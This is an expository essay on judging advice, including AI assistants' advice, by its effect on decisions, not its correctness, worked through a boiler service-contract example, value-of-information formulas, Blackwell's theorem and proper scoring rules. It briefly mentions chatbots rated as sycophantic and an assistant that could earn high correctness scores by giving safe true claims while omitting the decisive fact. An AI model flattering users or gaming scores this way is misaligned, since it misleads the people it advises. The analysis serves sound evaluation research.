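# Scoring Advice by Its Effect on Decisions Rather Than Its Correctness

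## What advice is for, and what a score can measure

Advice is information or judgement that one party gives to another who has a choice to make. There are two broad ways to score it. A *correctness score* compares what the adviser said with the truth, or with a reference answer used in its place. *Decision value* is how much better off the person can expect to be choosing with the advice than without it. The two measures often agree, but they can differ, which matters a good deal for AI assistants because developers train and select them on scores. Ideas about this difference come mostly from decision analysis, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University named in 1966, and from meteorology, where forecasters and their users have long disagreed about what makes a forecast good.

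### An old boiler

A homeowner's old boiler has a 0.3 probability of breaking down before spring. A breakdown would cost her $1,500, but she can buy a service contract for $300 that covers the whole repair.

She has two options, and there is one uncertain event that she can't control. Each combination has a cost:

| | Breakdown (probability 0.3) | No breakdown (probability 0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
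| Buy the contract | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Do not buy | $1,500 | $0 | $450 |

The last column weights each cost by its probability. Without the contract, her average cost is 0.3 × $1,500 + 0.7 × $0 = $450. With it, she pays $300 whatever happens. Buying therefore saves her $150 on average, even though she won't use the contract in seven winters out of ten. Buying is her uninformed choice, the one she should make if she knows only these general odds.

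The contract is not worthwhile if the probability of a breakdown is below 0.2, since 0.2 × $1,500 is $300. That probability is her *action threshold*. Weather forecasters use the same rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, a note for users of Europe's medium-range forecasts, Palmer and Richardson (2014) advise taking a precaution when the probability of the bad event times the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution.

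Costs in dollars are a simplification. What the theory really averages is *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

a sum over the possible outcomes o, where P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. If each dollar of cost is one unit of utility lost, buying has an expected utility of −300 and not buying −450. The theory's advice is to take the option with the higher number.

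Utility isn't always proportional to money. Bernoulli's example in 1738 was a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, which a rich man can sensibly buy but a pauper can't. Suppose the homeowner has no savings and a $1,500 bill would put her into expensive debt. She might then count the bill as ten times as bad as the $300 fee, rather than five times. Her threshold would drop from 0.2 to 0.1, so at a probability of 0.15 she should buy the contract even though the fee is more than the expected bill.

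An adviser therefore needs to know more than the order of the advisee's preferences. The encyclopedia entry shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If the outcomes "dry without an umbrella", "dry but carrying one" and "wet" have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

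Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose under uncertainty, though it has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, lists four problems for it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. These cause fairly little trouble in the boiler case. Aversion to risk only strengthens the argument for the contract. Imprecise probabilities matter more, since nobody knows that 0.3 is exactly right, but the estimate could be somewhat too high and the true probability would still be above the 0.2 threshold.

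The utilities here are the homeowner's own. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, describes the method as a way of representing the decision maker's information and preferences. An adviser who thinks she worries too much about debt may tell her so, but on this approach he can't replace her utilities with his own without telling her and call the result good advice.

### Four places to attach a score

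Suppose she asks an adviser, human or AI, about the contract. The adviser might say, "The pump in this model tends to fail after fifteen years." This is a factual claim that anyone with the repair records can check.

The adviser might also give a probability, such as "There is a 30% chance of a breakdown this winter." One winter can't show this to be right or wrong, because a 30% forecast allows for either result. A scorer needs many such forecasts and a rule for marking them. The rule should preferably be a proper scoring rule, under which an adviser expects to score best by reporting honestly.

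"Buy the contract" is a *recommendation*, which says that a particular person should take a particular option. Whether it is a good one depends on more than the state of the boiler. Suppose a neighbour has an identical boiler but can fix most faults himself, so that a breakdown costs him $600. His expected cost without the contract is $180, which is less than the contract's $300 price, so he shouldn't buy it. The same recommendation can therefore be right for one person and wrong for another even when they agree on every fact and probability.

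Finally, a scorer can look at what the person does. This requires a *baseline*, which is what the person would have decided without the advice. "Buy the contract" does nothing for a homeowner who was going to buy it anyway. The same advice is worth $150 to her sister, who has the same boiler and the same stakes but had planned to go without. Decision value therefore can't be a property of the words alone. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) includes this comparison in its model of AI-assisted choice, with a benchmark decision maker who acts only on the information available before the AI's input.

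People can also prefer one adviser to another without acting differently on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. A survey of the participants would therefore have favoured the chatbots, even though donations did not differ across the conditions.

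Even a large shift in donations would have shown only *uptake*, which is how far people move towards the advice, whether or not it is good. Advice has decision value only if the move also leaves them better off. A persuasive salesman may get high uptake for boiler contracts from people like the neighbour, even if the contracts don't benefit them.

### True and useless, rough and useful

The homeowner might get this reply: "Older boilers break down more often than new ones. Repairs can cost over a thousand dollars. Contracts differ in what they cover, and whether one makes sense depends on your circumstances." Every sentence is true, but she had planned to buy the contract and still buys it, so the reply's decision value is zero.

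A different adviser asks for the serial number and replies, "The manufacturer replaced the weak pump in your boiler in 2019. Your chance of a breakdown this winter is about 5%, so skip the contract." Suppose the replacement actually happened in 2021 and the right probability for a boiler with the new pump is 10%. Both the date and the probability in the reply are wrong, but at 10% her expected cost is $150 without the contract and $300 with it. She skips it and saves $150 in expectation.

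A fact-checker would pass the first reply and mark down the second. An adviser who said 10% and gave the right date would have helped her exactly as much as the second reply did. Its errors were harmless because 5% and 10% are both below her threshold of 20%. If the true figure had been 25%, the same advice would have left her facing an expected cost of $375 to save a $300 fee. How much an error matters depends on whether it moves her estimate across the threshold where her choice should change, and a score based only on the size of the error doesn't measure this.

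Meteorologists have described similar cases. *Forecast verification*, a guide that specialists maintain, describes a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region. The storms occur, but not in the spots the model predicted. Most standard measures would rate that forecast as poor, yet it could be very useful to a forecaster who has to warn the public. Conversely, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is highly accurate but of little use to anyone. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, imagine a forecaster who is always wrong. A sensible user would prepare for the opposite and do very well. They admit that the example is contrived, and it works only if the user has noticed that the forecaster is always wrong.

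There is also some evidence of a gap between forecasting well and giving helpful advice among AI advisers. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models advised agents in simulated worlds. Advice from Opus and Sol brought larger estimated gains than advice from Kimi, even though both scored lower than Kimi at forecasting by association, which is roughly the extension of observed patterns. Opus and Sol were better at inferring hidden beliefs and predicting the direction of an action's effect. The gains are estimates from a sandbox, and the advice went to software agents rather than people, so the result shows that the two rankings can differ but not how often they do.

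### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

The classic statement of the distinction comes from Allan Murphy, a professor at Oregon State University who pioneered the evaluation of probabilistic weather forecasts. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, argued that forecasters and users were talking past each other because "good" had three meanings:

- *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really thinks.
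- *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what then happens.
- *Value* is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

Quality corresponds to a correctness score and value to decision value. Consistency means that the adviser says what he believes. Suppose an adviser correctly believes that the homeowner's chance of a breakdown is 10%, but says 25% because he expects no blame for being too cautious. She buys the contract and is $150 worse off in expectation than if he had told her what he thought. The stated figure is also further from the truth, so both quality and value suffer. Murphy showed by example that consistency affects both. It is also the hardest of the three to check because, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out, the forecaster's private judgement is by definition unavailable to anyone else.

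Murphy also warned that the relation between quality and value is not a straight line, and that value may even fall as measured quality rises if the measure captures only one aspect of quality. Doswell and Brooks show how this can happen with a common measure, the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted. A forecaster can raise this share by predicting the event more often, but users who are harmed by false alarms then lose out. In the boiler case, an adviser who predicts a breakdown for every old boiler will catch every breakdown. His prediction doesn't help the homeowner, who was going to buy anyway, and the neighbour wastes money if he believes it.

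Murphy was writing about forecasts. A forecaster who says "30%" leaves the choice to the user, but an adviser who says "buy" has also judged what is at stake for the user. Murphy's scheme has no separate category for that judgment, which is one reason to score an AI assistant's recommendations apart from its forecasts.

### The opening case for each side

A correctness score is attractive because someone who knows nothing about the user can work it out. In the homeowner's case, the scorer can use repair records to find out what happened to the pump. Measuring decision value requires knowing her stakes and her baseline, and nobody can observe the baseline once she has the advice. Doswell and Brooks wanted weather services to measure value, but they acknowledged the difficulty. They thought it inadequate to ask users how valuable the forecasts were or what they would pay for them. A proper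 estimate needs the costs and losses that users would have had without the forecasts, and some businesses keep such figures secret because they think the figures give them a competitive advantage.

A correctness score also stays the same from one user to the next. *Wind Energy* (2013), a review of forecasting for wind power, defines quality as how well forecasts describe the process, regardless of what anyone later does with them. Value, however, depends on the user. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of rain forecast for Europe in the summer of 2014. For users whose precautions were either very cheap or very expensive relative to the possible loss, the forecast from a single high-resolution run was no more valuable than knowing how often it usually rains, but it did have value for users in between. A score based on value also penalizes the forecaster when users handle a good forecast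 badly.

Gains to different people are also hard to add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that utilities built from each person's preferences share no common unit, so without further assumptions there is no fact about whether one person gained more than another. A tester who wants a single decision-value score for an assistant with many users has to add such an assumption. One option is to count everyone's gains in dollars, but this ignores Bernoulli's point that the same sum matters more to a pauper than to a rich man.

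But people ask for advice because they have something to decide. Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and that they acquire it by influencing what users do. Research on how people use AI assistants partly supports him. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance was among the three most common topics of conversation, with writing and seeking information, and concluded that the chatbot provides economic value through decision support. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations, people wanted a view on what to do next in their own lives. Many users just want a fact, but people seeking this kind of guidance ask questions such as whether to take a job or move across the country, and a list of true statements may not help them at all.

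Neglecting value also hurts advisers. Doswell and Brooks describe a national weather service whose officials could not give policymakers any figures for the harm that budget cuts would do, which made the service an easy target for them.

How much the two sides disagree depends on how well correctness stands in for value to the user. Doswell and Brooks thought forecasts were unlikely to become more valuable to most users as they became less accurate, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. That seems right for a weather service, which forecasts rain and frost because people already plan around them. It is less reassuring for an AI assistant, whose answers can be about anything. An assistant could get a nearly perfect correctness score by sticking to safe claims, like the three about old boilers, and leaving out the one fact that would have changed the homeowner's mind.

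## How much a piece of advice can be worth

With no advice, the homeowner's best choice costs her $300. An adviser can lower that cost only by telling her something about the boiler before she decides. Decision analysts have a standard method for calculating how much a piece of information would lower it, before anyone has seen the information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in a 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*.

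### Perfect information

Imagine an adviser who always knows whether the boiler will break down. With probability 0.3 he tells her that it will, and she buys the contract for $300. With probability 0.7 he tells her that it won't, and she pays nothing. Her expected cost is 0.3 × $300 = $90, so he is worth $300 − $90 = $210 to her. This is the *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI = Σ_s p(s) max_a U(a, s) − max_a Σ_s p(s) U(a, s).

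Here s is a state of the world (breakdown or no breakdown), p(s) is its probability, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking option a in state s. The two terms differ only in when she chooses. In the first, she sees the state and then picks the best option for it. In the second, she has to pick one option for all states before seeing which one occurs.

Her expected regret from choosing without the information is the same number. She buys the contract and wastes $300 in seven winters out of ten, an average of $210 per winter. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this equivalence to model when people ask clarifying questions. It proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information.

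If the homeowner would otherwise make her best uninformed choice, the $210 is the most any adviser can add, so she can turn down a $250 survey without finding out how good the surveyor is.

### An adviser who is sometimes wrong

Real advisers make mistakes. Adviser A inspects boilers and flags 80% of those that will fail and 10% of those that won't. The formula for the *expected value of sample information* covers imperfect sources like him (the name comes from statisticians, who were thinking of tests on samples):

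EVSI = Σ_y p(y) max_a Σ_s p(s | y) U(a, s) − max_a Σ_s p(s) U(a, s),

where y is the message she gets and p(s | y) is the probability of each state once she has heard it.

A flags her boiler with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Given a flag, the probability of a breakdown is 0.24/0.31, or about 77%. Without a flag it is 0.06/0.69, or about 9%. Her action threshold is 20%, so she should buy the contract if A flags the boiler and skip it otherwise. She then pays the fee with probability 0.31 and the repair bill with probability 0.06, the chance that the boiler fails unflagged:

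0.31 × $300 + 0.06 × $1,500 = $93 + $90 = $183.

A is therefore worth $300 − $183 = $117, a little over half the value of perfect information.

His advice helps her only when he doesn't flag the boiler. If he flags it, she buys the contract, as she would have without him. If he gives the all-clear, she skips the contract and pays about $130 on average instead of $300.

Like the vague reply about old boilers, even precise information is worth nothing if it can't change her choice. Suppose she could find out whether the previous owner had the boiler serviced last year. Two-thirds of such boilers were serviced, and these have a 25% chance of breaking down. The rest have a 40% chance. Knowing which group hers is in would improve her forecast, but both figures are above 20%, so she buys the contract either way.

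Two pieces of information that are worthless separately can be valuable together. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*. There are two random bits, each 0 or 1, and the state depends only on whether they differ. The decision maker learns nothing about the state from one bit but can determine it exactly from both. A scorer who values each statement in an answer separately can therefore miss their combined value.

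### The cost of advice, and when to ask a question first

She should also subtract the costs of getting the advice. Suppose A charges $60. Reading his report takes half an hour, which she values at $10. She also has to wait a week for it without cover, and the 2% chance of a breakdown in that week costs her about $30. That leaves $17 of the $117. If A charged $80, she would do better to buy the contract without consulting him. Raiffa and Schlaifer called what remains after costs the net gain of sampling.

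An AI assistant answers at once and charges little, so the main drawback of its advice is usually the time the user spends on it, which matters for small decisions. If every sum in the boiler case were a hundred times smaller, A's advice would be worth $1.17, and few people would read a page of text for that.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that doesn't know enough about the user. Suppose the homeowner asks whether to buy the contract without mentioning who does her repairs. The assistant knows that four in five people who ask this would face a $1,500 bill, while the fifth is like the neighbour, who would do the repair himself for $600. If it has to answer immediately, it should recommend buying, since that is right for most people. But people like the neighbour then pay $300 instead of an expected $180. Asking "Could you do the repair yourself?" saves $120 in one case out of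 five, so the question is worth $24 on average, which easily justifies taking a few seconds of the user's time.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a rule for AI agents. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b),

where b is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, b_y is its belief after hearing answer y, and V is the expected utility of the best action under a given belief. The agent subtracts a cost c for the user's effort and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

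The common alternative of asking a question whenever the model's confidence is below some cut-off ignores the stakes. In one test by Dong and colleagues, a correct guess earned 1 point if the agent was naming an animal and 10 if it was diagnosing a disease, so the same doubt justified more questions in the diagnosis game. Across this and two other tasks, choosing flights and shopping online, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

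Another alternative is to ask whatever would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that such questions may be irrelevant to the task. For example, learning the boiler's service history reduces uncertainty but doesn't change the decision. They used simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, to test an agent that estimates the value of information. Given some examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users, so the tests relied on assumed numbers for how much the questions would annoy a real person.

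Their work also shows that acting first may be just as good as asking a question if the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. The assistant could tell the homeowner, "Buy the contract, assuming you'd have to pay someone for repairs," and let her object if she wouldn't. Objecting takes her no more effort than answering a question, and most users would have nothing to correct. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed such corrections, their agent asked fewer questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh asking against acting in this way. They generally asked for less clarification when given more computation, and apparently used it to polish the answer.

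The agent is limited because it looks only one question ahead. A question can be worth asking because it makes a later one useful, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out. "Do you own the house?" may not settle anything about the contract, but if the supposed homeowner is a tenant, the next question is whether her landlord pays for repairs.

### When one adviser is better for everyone

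In one kind of case, a tester can conclude that one adviser is better than another for every decision users might face, without checking each decision.

Suppose A phones with his verdict and the homeowner's son takes the call. The son passes on every all-clear, but he forgets half of the warnings and reports that all is well. His mother now hears a warning for 40% of the boilers that will fail and 5% of those that won't. If she hears no warning, the probability of a breakdown is 0.18/0.845, or 21%. That is just above her threshold, so she should buy the contract whatever her son tells her. A's advice, which would have been worth $117 if she had heard it directly, is therefore worth nothing.

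The son's report is a *garbling* of A's. Anyone could produce it by adding noise to A's report, without looking at the boiler. It can't be more useful than A's report, since a person who hears A directly can reproduce it by tossing a coin to decide whether to ignore each warning. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the converse. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their options, stakes and prior beliefs, the other is a garbling of it.

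To put this in symbols, write each source as a table of probabilities with one column for each state and one row for each message. A's table, with its rows separated by a semicolon, is

E = (0.8, 0.1; 0.2, 0.9).

The first row gives the probability of a flag if the boiler will fail and if it won't, and the second gives the probability of an all-clear. Let V(E; p, U) be the expected utility of someone with prior beliefs p and utilities U who makes the best use of source E. Blackwell's theorem is then

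V(E; p, U) ≥ V(E′; p, U) for all p and U ⇔ E′ = GE for some G,

where, as *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) defines it, G is a matrix with no negative entries whose columns each add up to 1. The son is G = (0.5, 0; 0.5, 1), and multiplying gives E′ = (0.4, 0.05; 0.6, 0.95), the probabilities that his mother actually faces.

Most pairs of advisers aren't related like this. For example, an inspector might flag every boiler that will fail but also half of those that won't. The table shows what A and the inspector are worth to three people with identical boilers: the homeowner, the previous section's homeowner with no savings (for whom the repair bill is as bad as losing $3,000), and the neighbour.

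| | Action threshold | Expected cost without advice | Value of A | Value of the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 0.2 | $300 | $117 | $105 |
| Homeowner with no savings | 0.1 | $300 | $27 | $105 |
| Neighbour | 0.5 | $180 | $51 | $0 |

The homeowner with no savings can hardly afford a missed fault, so she should strongly prefer the inspector. The inspector's advice is worth nothing to the neighbour, because even a flagged boiler has only a 46% chance of failing, and the neighbour needs 50% before the contract is worthwhile. As *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) notes, if two people's utilities rank two sources in opposite orders, neither source can be a garbling of the other.

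With only two states, the comparison depends only on two error rates, the share of failures an adviser misses and the share of sound boilers he flags. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) covers this case. Here, a user can't reproduce either adviser's error rates by changing some of the other's advice at random. If the user treated enough of A's all-clears as flags that A flagged half of the sound boilers, as the inspector does, A would still miss 11% of the failures, while the inspector misses none. If the user ignored four out of five of the inspector's flags, the inspector's false alarm rate would fall to A's 10%, but he would catch only 20% of failures, compared with A's 80%.

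*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and notes that many sources are not comparable under it. This seriously limits any general ranking of advisers. A tester who ranks two advisers, by accuracy or any other measure, implicitly gives some users' decisions more weight than others' unless one adviser is a degraded version of the other. It would be better to state which decisions the ranking is for.

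### Potential value and realised value

All the figures so far are *potential* values, meaning what a person would gain by making the best possible use of the advice. The *realised* value is what people actually gain, and it can be much lower.

If the homeowner is nervous and follows A's all-clears only half the time, she gets half of the $117. If she buys the contract regardless, she gets nothing. She can also lose by trusting advice too much. Suppose she doesn't know that her son forgets things, and skips the contract whenever he reports no warning. Her expected cost is then $316.50, $16.50 more than if she had never asked. Information can hurt someone only if she misjudges how reliable it is, because otherwise she would know when to ignore it.

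Realised value can also exceed potential value, because the formulas start from the best uninformed choice and people don't always make it. The homeowner's sister was planning to go without a contract, at an expected cost of $450. If she follows A, her cost falls to $183, a gain of $267. She could have saved $150 of that without an inspection, by comparing the fee with the expected bill.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measured how much information is retained when people use AI advice. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 5,524 participants judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Each participant estimated the probability that a video was fake, then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise the estimate. For each set of answers, the researchers calculated how well an ideal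 decision maker could do if she saw only those answers and knew exactly how they related to the truth. They compared this with how well she could do using everything they had measured: the AI's predictions, the participants' own judgements and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's unaided judgements contained about 15%, which rose to about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions. They could have done much better by copying the predictions. These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as available, and seven labelled features surely don't capture everything in a video.

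In the earlier analysis by Guo and colleagues, unaided participants had the most left to gain from noticing a flickering face, a feature the AI's predictions already made good use of. Showing people the predictions narrowed this gap but didn't close it. A probability alone doesn't direct viewers to the edges of the face.

People can lose value in two ways when they have to choose between their own judgement and an AI's. They may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it in the wrong cases. Researchers have often defined appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this runs the two problems together. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and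 compare the person's results with two standards:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- The *rational benchmark* is the result of choosing as well as possible case by case, given all the information on hand.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 60, and a careful reader could tell which ones. The ideal decision maker follows the AI on those 60 and gets all 100 right. Someone who also follows it 60 times, but picks the cases at random, gets only 52 right on average, fewer than the 60 she would get by always deferring. She follows the AI as often as she should, so telling her to trust it more or less would miss the problem. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*, and the loss from following it too often or too rarely *reliance loss*.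 When they applied their framework to three well-known experiments, they found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

### What the advice adds to what the person knows

A's advice is worth $117 if the homeowner knows nothing about her boiler beyond the general odds. If she had already read the service records that A bases his verdict on, his advice might add nothing.

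Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model around this point. Let H be what the person knows, AI the signal from the AI system, and v the value of information when used optimally. The marginal value of the AI is

v(AI | H) = v(AI, H) − v(H),

the value of both together less the value of what the person already had. For squared error and some similar measures of loss, they prove that

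realised gain = v(AI | H) − behavioural penalty,

where the penalty reflects how far the person's decisions are from the best use of both signals. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the AI makes the person's decisions worse.

An AI's marginal value can be much higher or lower than its value on its own. For example, a disease might affect one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI might each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Taken alone, a flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. That may be too low to justify treatment, so each might be nearly worthless without the other. If their errors are independent, a flag from both raises the chance to 83%. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert, in the same way, may be very accurate but add almost nothing.

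The penalty in their main analysis comes from *correlation neglect*. The person treats the AI's view as independent confirmation even though both rest partly on the same evidence, and so counts that evidence twice. How much this matters depends on the overlap λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If λ is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, it helps only if its precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) is greater than

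(τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

where τ_0 is the precision of the person's starting estimate and τ_H that of her own evidence. If those two are equal and two-thirds of the AI's evidence is old news to her, an AI with less than two-thirds of the precision of her own evidence leaves her worse off than no AI at all. With still more overlap, above three-quarters in this case, the assisted person never beats both the unaided person and the AI alone.

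Amin and colleagues conclude that standalone benchmarks can mislead people choosing an AI assistant, because an AI may improve mainly on things its users already know. They have so far defined this overlap in knowledge only in a theoretical model, and they leave measuring it in real settings to future work.

A little experimental evidence supports the idea. In a task designed to produce a difference between two AI models, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with one of the models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. Averaged over three kinds of display, that model reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96. The advantage seems to have come entirely from the display that highlighted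 where the AI added information people lacked. With that display, the reductions were 6.94 points and 5.31 points respectively. With the other two displays, the model using the disguised features reduced error by 5.96 and 5.88 points, no more than the other model's overall average.

Good advice can worsen a decision even when nobody misreads it. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who hears from an AI and then decides how much effort to put into investigating for herself. The advice may make her confident enough to stop when she would otherwise have looked further. Stopping saves her effort, so it may be sensible from her point of view, but her final choice is worse on average. They prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as breakdown or no breakdown, but it can with three. For example, if the homeowner also has to worry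 about a carbon monoxide leak, reassuring advice about the pump might lead her to cancel an inspection that would have found the leak.

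## When accuracy scores measure decision value

Adviser A gives the right verdict on 87% of boilers. Adviser B flags 60% of the boilers that will fail and no others, and gives the right verdict on 88% of all boilers. B is slightly better by plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right.

He is worth much less to the homeowner, though. If B flags her boiler, which happens with probability 0.18, she buys the contract. If he doesn't, the chance of a breakdown is 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. That is below her 20% threshold, so she goes without. Her expected cost is

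0.18 × $300 + 0.12 × $1,500 = $54 + $180 = $234,

which makes B's advice worth $66, against $117 for A's.

B never raises a false alarm, but he misses 12 boilers in every 100, while A misses 6. A miss costs the homeowner $1,200, which is the repair bill less the fee she should have paid. A false alarm costs her the $300 fee, so A's advice is better for her. For the neighbour, an uncovered breakdown costs $600. The action threshold is then one half, a miss and a false alarm each cost $300, and B's advice is better.

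| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, per 100 boilers | 6 | 12 |
| False alarms, per 100 boilers | 7 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% |
| Value if a breakdown costs $1,500 | $117 | $66 |
| Value if a breakdown costs $600 | $51 | $54 |

Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $3 to the neighbour, and B's one extra point accounts for his $3 lead. Plain accuracy is decision value for someone to whom both errors cost the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, express this as

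accuracy = 1 − 2R(½),

where R(c) is the average cost of errors when a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. A test of an AI model that simply counts right answers makes the same assumption, unless it penalises some wrong answers more than others.

The assumption that all errors are equally harmful is often false. Flores and colleagues point out that judging a sentencing tool by its accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

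### Rewarding honest probabilities

A probability can suit both the homeowner and the neighbour because each can compare it with their own threshold, which a verdict of "flag" or "all-clear" doesn't allow. Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss model* and write the threshold as C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* extends the rule to precautions that work only partly. If the contract left the homeowner to pay the first $100 of any repair, it would protect her from $1,400 of the loss, and her threshold would rise from 20% to $300/$1,400, about 21%.

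Murphy showed in 1977 that fully reliable (calibrated) probability forecasts are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts at every ratio of cost to loss. Unreliable probability forecasts can be worth less than yes-or-no forecasts to some users, though in the cases he examined, moderately unreliable ones were still mostly worth more.

A scorer who wants probabilities must avoid rewarding advisers for misreporting them. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, define a scoring rule ℓ(p, x) as a penalty for forecasting p when the outcome is x, with x = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is *proper* if, for an event with true probability q,

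E[ℓ(q, x)] ≤ E[ℓ(p, x)] for every p.

It is *strictly* proper if any forecast other than q has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, (x − p)², which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Lower scores are better. The expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The adviser can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if he reports q. The adviser who believed that the chance of a breakdown was 10% but said 25% to avoid blame should, based on that belief, expect a score of 0.1125, instead of the 0.09 he could have expected if he had reported 10%.

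Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and x, an adviser who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so he would do best to claim certainty.

### From thresholds to the Brier score

We can connect a score to decisions by imagining many users who hear the same forecast p but have different thresholds c, since propriety alone doesn't make that connection.

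Dividing every cost by the loss L makes the precaution cost c and the loss 1. A false alarm then costs the user c, and a miss costs 1 − c. For the homeowner, these costs are $300/$1,500 = 0.2 and $1,200/$1,500 = 0.8. Each user takes the precaution if p is greater than c.

Suppose the event doesn't happen. Everyone whose threshold was below p has paid for nothing, and everyone else has lost nothing. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is

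∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

If the event does happen, the losers are those with thresholds above p, who went without protection:

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

In each case, the average loss from the mistakes people make by acting on the forecast is exactly half the Brier score.

A Brier score can be converted into dollars. Suppose a breakdown would cost any boiler owner $1,500 in repairs, and sellers offer owners contracts at prices spread evenly from $0 to $1,500. An owner's mistakes then cost, on average, half the Brier score times $1,500. If we read A's flag as a 77% chance of a breakdown and his all-clear as 9%, and B's as 100% and 15%, A's average Brier score is 0.109 and B's is 0.102. The average cost of mistakes is therefore $82 for owners who listen to A and $77 for owners who listen to B. Someone who always said 30% would score 0.21, and owners who listened to them would lose about $158 on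 average.

In 1966, Murphy related the Brier score to the gains of users whose cost-loss ratios are evenly spread. More generally, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average, over decision thresholds c, of the same simple penalties, c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. The rules differ only in the weight they give each threshold. This general result is usually credited to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), but *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces it back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, also in 1966.

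### The case for correctness scores

The best defence of scoring advice by its correctness is that accuracy scores can measure decision value. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) imagines Alice, who has some degree of belief that it will rain but doesn't yet know what she will need it for. She may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive, or accept a bet. The further her belief is from the truth, the more of these decisions she will get wrong. Averaging her losses over the decisions she might face always gives a proper scoring rule.

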